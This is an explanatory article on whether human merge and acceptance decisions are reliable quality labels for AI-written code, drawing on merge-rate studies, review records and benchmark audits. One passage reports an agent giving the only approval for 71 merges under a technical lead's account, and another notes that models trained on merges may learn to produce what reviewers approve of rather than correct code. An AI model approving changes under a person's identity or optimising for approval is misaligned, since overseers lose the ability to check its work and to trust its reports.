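# Human acceptance and merge decisions as quality labels for AI-generated code

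## How a merge decision becomes a quality label

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a code repository (a software project's files and their history) and submits changes with limited human direction. Automated tests can check only part of the quality of those changes. For the rest, companies and researchers often rely on whether a developer kept the code or a project's maintainer merged it. The record of that decision is an acceptance label. Code is labeled good if a person accepted or merged it and bad if a person rejected it. Evaluators use these labels to compare agents, and developers use them to train models, so a mistake in the labels can affect both the scores and the models.

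### One change, from submission to repair

In an invented example, a town library keeps its lending software on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code. In May, a user reports that the program charges a late fee for books returned on their due date. A volunteer gives the report to a coding agent. The agent rewrites the calculation to number the days of the year and subtract the due date's number from the return date's. It adds a test and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before it joins the project's main code.

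The project's automated tests, short programs that call the code with fixed inputs and compare the results with expected ones, now run. All of them pass, including the new one, which returns a book on its due date and expects a fee of zero. But the agent could read these tests while it worked, and it wrote one of them itself, so the pass is weaker evidence than it looks. People who grade agents prefer hidden tests, which the author of the code cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of hidden tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, as a sign that the change solves the reported problem. Tests in the second group passed before the change and must still pass, as a sign that nothing unrelated broke.

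The next step is review. A reviewer on GitHub can comment, request changes, or approve, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. Some projects block the merge until another collaborator has approved and the automated checks have passed. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists both requirements as common. The library's maintainer reads the dozen changed lines, asks for a clearer variable name, gets it, and approves. Merging the pull request then adds its changes to the project's main code and gives the change the acceptance label "good".

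The change is flawed, though. Code is flawed if it fails to do what was asked or breaks something else, whether or not anyone has noticed. Day numbers restart at 1 every January, so a book due on 30 December (day 364) and returned on 9 January (day 9) is counted as 355 days early, and the program charges nothing. No test covered a loan that ran across New Year, and the maintainer didn't think of that case either.

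In January a librarian notices the fault, and another volunteer rewrites two lines. This is a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs a fault introduced by an earlier merged change. If the maintainer had instead undone the whole May change, that would have been a revert. A reversal is either a revert or a verified follow-up fix, taken as late evidence against a merged change. Follow-up fixes need verifying because many later edits to the same lines don't repair anything.

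Researchers can also track merged lines without looking for faults. Churn is the amount of merged code that developers rewrite or delete within a set time, and line survival is how long a merged line stays unmodified. A hazard ratio is how likely one group of lines, such as agent-written ones, is to change at any moment relative to another group, such as human-written ones. All these measurements can miss events that happen after observation ends, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. For example, a researcher who downloaded the library's history in November would have found a clean record.

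### Three acts called acceptance

The maintainer's merge is only one of the things people mean when they say a developer "accepted" AI-written code.

The smallest acceptance decision is whether to take an inline suggestion. As the developer types, the editor proposes the next few words or lines, and the developer presses Tab to accept them. Not pressing Tab usually counts as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a completion model on live feedback, treats Tab as acceptance and treats ten seconds without Tab, or any other edit, as rejection. This rule also records a rejection when the developer is interrupted and doesn't respond in time.

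A developer can also accept an agent's edits at the end of a working session by committing them, which saves a chosen set of changes to the repository's history. Keeping edits is a matter of degree, unlike merging a pull request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. Of all the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into a commit, or 65.4% excluding code that agents themselves overwrote along the way. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tracks edits for longer. Its "Keep Rate", described by Heule and Katz in *Continually improving our agent harness*, is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals.

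A merge accepts a whole pull request or none of it and gives the code to everyone who works from the project's main version, which makes it, in principle, the most consequential of the three. Anyone with push access (permission to write to the repository) can merge, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. If auto-merge is on, GitHub merges the pull request automatically once the project's requirements are met, so the last human decision may have come earlier, or may have been only the decision to turn on auto-merge.

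These acts also differ in who can see them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that completions accepted inside an editor leave almost no trace in the repository, whereas coding agents leave many traces in files, commits and pull requests. The companies that make the tools therefore hold most of the data on accepted completions. Merges in open-source projects are public, and most research from outside those companies is about them.

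Much of that research draws on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025, with reviews and comments for a curated subset of 33,596 from the more popular projects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), the paper behind the first version, identified agents' pull requests by Devin's bot account, branch names that begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The dataset therefore omits agent work without such a mark, as well as everything agents have done after 1 August 2025.

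The account that opens a pull request affects how useful its merge is as a quality label. Copilot and Devin work through their own bot accounts. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent, who may well be able to merge them too. In a later and larger collection of review comments, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 43% of the comments on Claude Code pull requests concerned work submitted by an owner, member or collaborator of the repository, compared with 1% for Copilot. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* also found that only 24.2% of the pull requests in AIDev's curated subset received a formal review. Some of the rest surely had a careful reader who left no record, but a merge in this data can mean that one person started the agent,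 glanced at the output and merged it.

### Why evaluators and trainers want the label

Hidden tests are an alternative to this loose label, but they also err in both directions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a finite set of tests samples only part of what a program has to do, so some flawed changes pass. Other tests require details that the task never mentioned, so valid solutions fail. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken, counting both kinds of fault as well as unclear or misleading instructions.

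Expert judgement could settle many of these cases, but it is expensive. In that audit, OpenAI had five experienced engineers review every task that an automated filter had flagged. Acceptance labels cost almost nothing by comparison, because people produce them during their normal work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's completion model handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model directly on which suggestions users accept. For its agent model, Composer, each training cycle starts from billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, and the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

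Apart from their price, human decisions are attractive as labels because they reflect the reactions of real users. Developers train most coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Real users get annoyed by things that test writers didn't anticipate.

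### Correct is narrower than worth merging

That breadth is useful, but it means that an acceptance label mixes several judgements. From here on, a change is correct if it does what was asked and breaks nothing else. A change worth merging should also follow the project's style, stay within its proper scope, and not make the code harder to maintain. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a functionally correct patch may still introduce, including needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) likewise separates functional correctness from maintainability, which is how easily and safely the code can be changed later.

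Suppose the library's agent had got the dates right, but had written 300 lines of its own calendar code when the project already had a suitable date function. A sensible maintainer would reject the change even though it was correct. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and traced most rejections to project context, such as an alternative solution or the size of the change, rather than to inherent flaws in the code. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) name reviewer attention, repository policy and contributor relationships as other influences on merge outcomes.

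"Worth merging" may be the right standard for a team choosing what to ship, but it differs somewhat from whether the code works. How well a merge indicates working code depends on how often reviewers accept each kind of change.

### A model with three numbers

Let q be the share of submitted changes that are correct. Let a be the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct change, and b the chance that a reviewer accepts a flawed one. b is the false approval rate. Accepted changes come from both groups, so

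acceptance rate = qa + (1 − q)b

and the share of accepted changes that are in fact correct, the label precision, is

label precision = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Take q = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and follow 100 changes:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Flawed | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is 66%. Of the 66 accepted changes, 54 were correct, so the precision of the "good" label is about 82%. The other 12 were flawed, and the library's late-fee change would be one of them. The "bad" label is wrong about as often, since 6 of the 34 rejected changes, about 18%, were correct.

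Precision can also be expressed as odds. Among accepted changes, the odds of correct to flawed are q/(1 − q) multiplied by a/b. In the example, that is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 correct changes for every flawed one. Review contributes the ratio a/b. If reviewers accept flawed changes as readily as correct ones, as in a project that merges everything, the ratio is 1 and precision equals q, whatever the acceptance rate. A merge then gives no information about whether a change is correct.

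If a better agent raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 and the reviewers stay as they were, acceptance rises to 78% and precision to 92%. If the agent stays the same but the reviewers are rushed, so that b doubles to 0.6, acceptance also rises to 78%, but precision falls to 69%. Anyone who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell these cases apart, and that rate is usually all a platform can count.

This ambiguity appears in data from Baumann and colleagues. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the human and agent shared the writing. These rates alone don't show whether the agent's output was closer to what users wanted in the first group or users checked it less carefully.

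The model is crude because it classifies every change as either correct or flawed and treats b as a single number. Reviewers surely catch a crash more often than a mistake that only shows up in January, so b depends on the mix of flaws as well as on the reviewer. The three acts of acceptance also need separate values of a and b, since pressing Tab is a very different decision from merging a pull request.

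Both a and b may depend on the reviewer's time and skill, the project's rules, the kind of flaw, and whether the model has learned to produce code people approve of. Later events may also correct the label. The January fix could change the library's label from "good" to "bad" eight months late, but only because a librarian noticed the missing fees, and only if somebody connects the fix to the change that made it necessary.

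## What acceptance and rejection record in practice

The model with q, a and b assumes that a reviewer judges each change. In real repositories, many merges have no record of a human reviewer, and researchers who read rejected pull requests found that well under half had a clear fault in the code. An acceptance rate combines all of these cases.

### Acceptance rates by agent

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had opened in the same projects without the agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others had a single commit, which the researchers counted as merged "without revisions". This definition is loose, since a second commit can be as minor as renaming a variable or as major as fixing code that didn't work. The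 agent's pull requests all date from roughly the first two months after Claude Code's release in February 2025.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found lower merge rates for the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev's curated subset. Projects had merged 65.0% of them, closed 26.1% without merging, and left 8.9% open. The merge rate was lowest for Copilot (42.4%) and Devin (42.9%) and highest for Codex (81.6%). Copilot ranks last partly because of right-censoring, since more than a fifth of its pull requests were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. Among closed pull requests, Copilot's merge rate is 54.2% and Devin's is 44.3%.

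The repository affects merge rates even more than the open cases do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. Codex had a raw merge rate of 90.0% and Claude Code 75.8%. The paper also estimates each agent's merge rate in an average project, using a model that gives every project its own baseline. Claude Code's estimated rate was 84.3% and Codex's was 73.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

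| Agent | Bug fixes, all | Bug fixes, closed only | Python projects, raw | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 57.4% | 72.5% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 68.4% | 77.0% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 42.4% | 54.2% | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 42.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Codex's drop after the adjustment suggests that much of its work went to projects that merge nearly everything. Other studies also found large differences between repositories. Farrag cites work in which more popular repositories merged agent pull requests less often. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, found that acceptance was 37% in repositories where the agent was new and 70% in those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests.

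Developers also give agents different kinds of work. In samples of merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 18.8% of Claude Code's pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the developers' own pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than tasks that need broad knowledge of the project. An agent that people use for typo fixes will therefore tend to look better on merge rate than one they use for new features.

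Copilot and Devin, the two agents with their own bot accounts, have the two lowest rates in three of the table's four columns. Their code may have been worse, or their rates may be lower because a bot's pull request has to wait for somebody to merge it. None of the four columns separates these explanations, so none can be used to rank the agents by code quality.

All these rates describe agents from 2025, several model generations ago, and they may not have risen as agents improved. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarizes a study of 294 repositories in which pull requests increased during 2025 while merge rates fell. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). At that volume, maintainers may reject a larger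 share even if the average pull request has improved.

### Merges without a reviewer

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, merged or not, for any trace of review. It found none on 61.4% of them. Another 23% or so had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human review. People may have read some of these without leaving a record.

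In repositories with pull requests from both AI agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests had no visible human participation, nearly the same as the 69.2% for people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones, so comment counts overstate how much human evaluation agents' code receives.

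*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, weighting each project equally, projects merged an average of 34.5% of their agent pull requests and 30.5% of their human ones without human review. When someone did look at an agent's pull request, it was most often only the person who had invoked the agent, while human-written ones routinely involved a second person. A check by the person who ran the agent counts as independent review if the agent is considered the author, but not if the agent is considered a tool, because that person is then checking their own work.

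In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) described 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, 6,618 of them by humans, using 64 features in six groups: the size of the change and its commits, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues, and the review discussion. They fitted a regression model to predict merges from these features and measured how much explanatory power it lost when they removed each group. Submitter attributes accounted for most of the total loss, with 69% for human pull requests and 76% for agents'. Reviews and discussion came second, with 7% and 5%.

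One feature in the submitter group records whether the person who opened the pull request also integrated it. When they did, the odds of a merge were about 219 times as high for human pull requests and 5,419 times as high for agents'. These ratios are suspiciously large. The study counts open pull requests as unmerged, and nobody has integrated those yet, so the feature may partly reveal the outcome it is used to predict. The simple percentages are easier to trust. Among merged pull requests, the submitter did the merging for 77.5% of the agent ones and 57.6% of the human ones.

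Given one merged and one unmerged agent pull request at random, the model ranked the merged one higher about 96% of the time, although none of its six feature groups directly measures whether the code works. Correctness may still have influenced which pull requests were merged. A developer who runs an agent five times, discards four bad attempts and opens a pull request only for the fifth would produce the same pattern with good code, and the discarded attempts would never appear in the data. In that case, the developer judged the code's quality before opening the pull request, and the merge only records that they followed through.

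Merge speed may also reflect the people and projects that use agents rather than the agents' code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison across 391 Java repositories, found that agent-supported pull requests took a median of 0.6 hours to merge and human ones 9.7 hours, even though the agent-supported ones changed more code. Most of these repositories are tiny, with a median of three stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and three people submitting pull requests, so the submitter may often be the owner. In the same-developer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, the medians were 1.23 hours with the agent and 1.04 without, and the merge times did not differ significantly.

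Companies may be merging more code without review too. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, compared each client's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption and reported 31.3% more merges without any review when adoption was highest.

Even when a reviewer is involved, the label can be attached to the wrong code, because the agent or the reviewer may have changed the code before the merge. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% they saw neither feedback that led to a revision nor a commit by a reviewer. In 7.7% the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits before merging, commonly to supply missing tests or meet project conventions. These interventions occurred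 in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex.

When a pull request is repaired before merging, the merge is evidence about the final version. Watanabe and colleagues found bug fixes in 47.7% of the revisions to Claude Code's pull requests, so quite a few changes labeled "good" contained a bug when the agent first submitted them. Training a model on the agent's first version with the final version's label rewards those bugs.

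### Rejections without a fault

Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests, with two annotators for each. They classed 35.7% as clear agent failures, where checks failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicates, inactivity or a submission to the wrong place. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Even if all of these were agent failures, failures would account for only 69% of the rejections. However, the annotators classified reasons without running the code, so some of the duplicates may also have been broken.

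Clear failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections but 24.2% of Devin's. Devin's rejections were most often for workflow reasons. Judging code quality by the number of rejections would therefore penalize Devin for many that had little to do with its code.

Alam and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already resolved the issue. Failing tests accounted for 18.1%, incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%, inactivity for 9.2%, and obsolete or unimportant issues for 8.0%. Technical causes, which include failing tests, incorrect or incomplete fixes, and build and deployment failures, made up about 39%. The reasons again differed by agent. Failing tests accounted for 50 of Codex's 91 closed fixes, while inactivity accounted for 27 of Devin's 50.

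Closure for inactivity is usually automatic. A bot closes the pull request after a set period without updates. If the library's maintainer had been away all summer, a bot might have closed the late-fee change and given it the label "bad". The code was flawed, so the label would have been right, but only by luck, because a perfect version of the change would have received it too. In the model, events like this lower both a and b and add no information about the code.

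Watanabe and colleagues found no explanatory comment on 59 of 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. Their conclusion that most rejections stem from project context rather than flaws in the code therefore rests on the other 33. Four of those had technical shortcomings, and five existed only to trigger automated checks and were never meant to be merged. In the bug-fix study by Alam and colleagues, only 4.0% of closures lacked a rationale. The difference is probably due in part to method, because the annotators in that study also traced linked issues and commit histories to work out what had happened.

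A newer kind of rejection depends on how the pull request looks or who sent it. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, low-value generated contributions. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The monthly count rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 335 in July 2026. The counts are lower bounds, since many maintainers presumably use other words or none.

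Projects merged only 11 of these pull requests, and the median unmerged one stayed open for about six hours. The merge rate means little, because maintainers tend to apply the mark as they reject the work. According to the paper's abstract, "most" cases were closed or marked without a reason, but its table of reasons lists 439 such cases out of 1,779, about a quarter. That is still the largest category, and 339 of those cases came from the two heavily affected projects. In 141 cases the maintainer cited a breach of the project's AI policy, in 117 only that the pull request looked AI-generated, in 82 the contributor's profile, in 64 an incorrect fix, and in 42 a failed build.

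These maintainers may well have been right most of the time. Someone who has read hundreds of bad generated changes can learn to spot the next one, and a project with few volunteers doesn't have time to test everything. But a rejection based on appearance gives a correct change by an unknown contributor the same label as a broken one. Some projects reject changes without looking at the code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, so the same patch might be accepted if it came from a trusted contributor.

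### AI reviewers in the decision

On many projects, another AI system is now the first to review a pull request. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 207 open-source projects up to February 2026 as they moved from human review to AI-assisted review. Once AI agents had begun reviewing, they took part in 36% of reviewed pull requests in projects that adopted AI gradually, 76% in those that adopted agents rapidly, and 93% in those that had already relied on simpler AI reviewers. The researchers selected projects that had made this transition, so the figures don't describe GitHub as a whole.

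In these projects, humans can contribute very little to a review. Where an agent opened the review, or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, after which a human added one short comment. In one example, the human wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. Such reviews were faster than human-only ones in two of the three groups of projects. Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in review quality, though they measured quality by warning signs in the process, such as one reviewer handling most of an author's work, rather than by the faults reviewers missed.

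An AI system can also give the approval. GitHub added a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number a repository requires, and administrators can restrict it to certain files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). AI approvals can be harder to recognize when agents use people's accounts. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) found that an agent using the technical lead's account gave the only approval for 71 of 263 merges at one startup.

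When a model does some or all of the reviewing, the label's false approval rate b depends partly or wholly on that model. If the reviewing model has the same weaknesses as the coding agent, it will tend to approve the flaws that the agent tends to produce. A developer who trains on these merges as "human feedback" would be training one model partly on another's approvals.

### Events behind the two labels

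"Merged" and "rejected" cover at least a dozen different events, and only some of them provide much evidence of whether the code is correct.

| Event | Label | Evidence about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter merges their own pull request | Merged | The submitter's opinion, if they read the code |
| A maintainer merges without comment | Merged | Unknown: a careful reading and no reading leave the same record |
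| The agent revises its code after objections, and the reviewer merges it | Merged | Fairly good for the final version; the first version had a problem |
| A reviewer adds commits and then merges | Merged | Applies to the joint result, not to the agent's version |
| An AI reviewer inspects the change and a person briefly agrees | Merged | Depends mostly on the AI reviewer |
| An AI system's approval meets the project's requirement | Merged | Depends on the AI reviewer alone, unless a person also checks |
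| Tests fail, or a reviewer finds that the change does not work | Rejected | Strong evidence of a flaw, unless the test or reviewer is wrong |
| Another pull request solves the problem first | Rejected | None |
| Activity stops and a bot closes the pull request | Rejected | Little or none |
| The submitter only wanted to run the automated checks | Rejected | None |
| The project refuses AI-written code or unknown contributors | Rejected | None |
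| A maintainer thinks the change looks AI-generated | Rejected | Weak |
| A maintainer closes the pull request without a reason | Rejected | Unknown |

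## Merge decisions compared with tests and with re-running the code

Researchers can measure how much a merge decision reveals about the code by checking the same changes with tests or by re-running the code, then counting the disagreements. Maintainers reject many patches that pass hidden tests, and they merge many performance fixes that don't make the code faster. Some of these disagreements come from faults in the other checks rather than from reviewers' mistakes.

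### Patches that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts screened for fairness, and it counts a task as solved when the patch passes the hidden tests. In one experiment, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and judged whether they would merge them. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

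The maintainers worked in GitHub's normal review page, on private copies of their projects restored to the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any objection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. Nobody told them whether a patch came from a person or a model, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The researchers also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

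The researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On that basis, the models' merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below their test score. Dividing each merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%, reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or a third after the division. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down more than 40% of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest, though the pytest figure depends on one person's standards.

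The maintainers objected mainly that a patch didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of too low quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for quality can still be correct. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. If the maintainers were right, the hidden tests had missed those faults.

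Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on whether tests or maintainers judge its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests, but that task length fell to about 8 minutes when success was judged by the maintainers' decisions.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The merge rate improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. In scikit-learn, the merge rate improved faster than the test score. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

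The review conditions differed from normal ones. The maintainers couldn't run the project's tests or style checks, although they knew that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. The researchers told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually answer the objections and try again, so "changes requested" is a milder verdict than "rejected" suggests. The maintainers also earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They probably read more carefully than the average person who merges an agent's pull request, often without leaving any sign of having read it.

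### What the division by 68% assumes

In the model with q, a and b, the division treats the 47 human patches as correct ones, so that their acceptance rate estimates a. Dividing the acceptance rate of the models' patches by a gives

(qa + (1 − q)b) / a = q + (1 − q)b/a.

This is sure to equal q, the share of correct patches, only if b is zero (maintainers never accept a flawed patch) and a is the same for AI and human authors. If maintainers accept correct AI patches less often than correct human ones, the result is too low, unless the flawed patches they accept happen to offset the error.

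The researchers illustrate the division with a model that has a raw merge rate of 34%, which becomes 50%. Other assumptions about the reviewers lead from the same 34% to very different answers:

| Chance of accepting a correct AI patch | Chance of accepting a flawed AI patch | Share of AI patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 68% |

The assumption about b is less bad than it looks, because a maintainer's approval of a flawed patch counted only if the patch had also passed the tests. The assumption about a is harder to defend, because the human patches were already part of these projects. A maintainer may have recognized some of them, which would presumably have made approval more likely.

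The baseline also uses only 47 patches. If 32 of them were accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, so a raw 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjusting for the baseline. The study's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is also a direct test of the acceptance label. All of those patches had already been accepted, yet current maintainers of the same projects rejected about one in three. Most of the objections were probably minor, since the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. When the researchers counted 80% progress as a pass, which discounts some objections about finishing touches, the models' raw pass rate was still 23.8 points below their test score.

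### Faults in the tests

The researchers assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid solution among them for only one issue. But the researchers did not choose these patches at random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is less reassuring. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these tasks, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task asked for type information in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never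 mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that nobody had requested. One description covered a single bug, while its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

The 59.4% and the one issue in 27 measure different things, since tests that can reject a good solution don't always do so. But OpenAI looked at tasks that models often fail, which is where false rejections would be concentrated. If maintainers would accept some of the wrongly rejected patches, the models' true merge rate is higher than the experiment found, and the gap is narrower.

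Passing test results can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter it had learned from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task did not mention it.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Its engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while its AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-based review for 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a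 third of the broken ones.

Both benchmarks depend partly on merge decisions, because they take their tasks, tests and reference solutions from changes that maintainers merged. OpenAI blames this for part of the trouble, because people wrote those tests to check one particular change rather than to define what any valid solution must do.

### Grading by a maintainer's written standard

Cognition, the company behind Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's merge decision into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it.

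The grader adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them, along with the project's build and style checks. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail to show that they detect the problem. It checks which files the patch touches and how much it adds. A language model then compares the patch with written criteria for readability and project conventions. For tasks with many possible solutions, a language model also adjusts names and wording in the tests, so that a valid patch doesn't fail because it gives a function a different name. A patch that misses any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets.

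One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the right text, so the patch would pass a test of the output and counts as correct here. But it was not worth merging, because the maintainer had made this a blocking fault on the grounds that anyone who later changed where the function sends its text would split the warning in two.

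To strengthen the criteria, each task's author tried to write a wrong solution that would pass and a valid one that would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, although in one place they apply the figure only to wrong solutions that pass. The tasks are private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside listing of the results, takes its scores from Cognition.

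Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps the method and adds larger tasks with 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix it in both places. At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. The share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the FrontierCode score and may be well above it, because a patch that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others.

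FrontierCode also raises doubts about human merges. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability, which it reported to the maintainers. Some of the differences may only reflect requirements that the benchmark added, but they are still a reason not to assume that all 47 human patches in the maintainer experiment were correct.

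The benchmark measures patches against what a maintainer wants after a week of thought, which is a stricter and more consistent standard than an ordinary merge decision. But it can't include anything the maintainer didn't foresee.

### Merged speed-ups, measured again

Maintainers can also merge code that would fail a measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories, up to October 2025. A performance fix should make a program faster or reduce the resources it uses without changing its results, so ordinary tests can't show whether it worked, and someone has to measure it. Projects had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the threads that ended in rejection.

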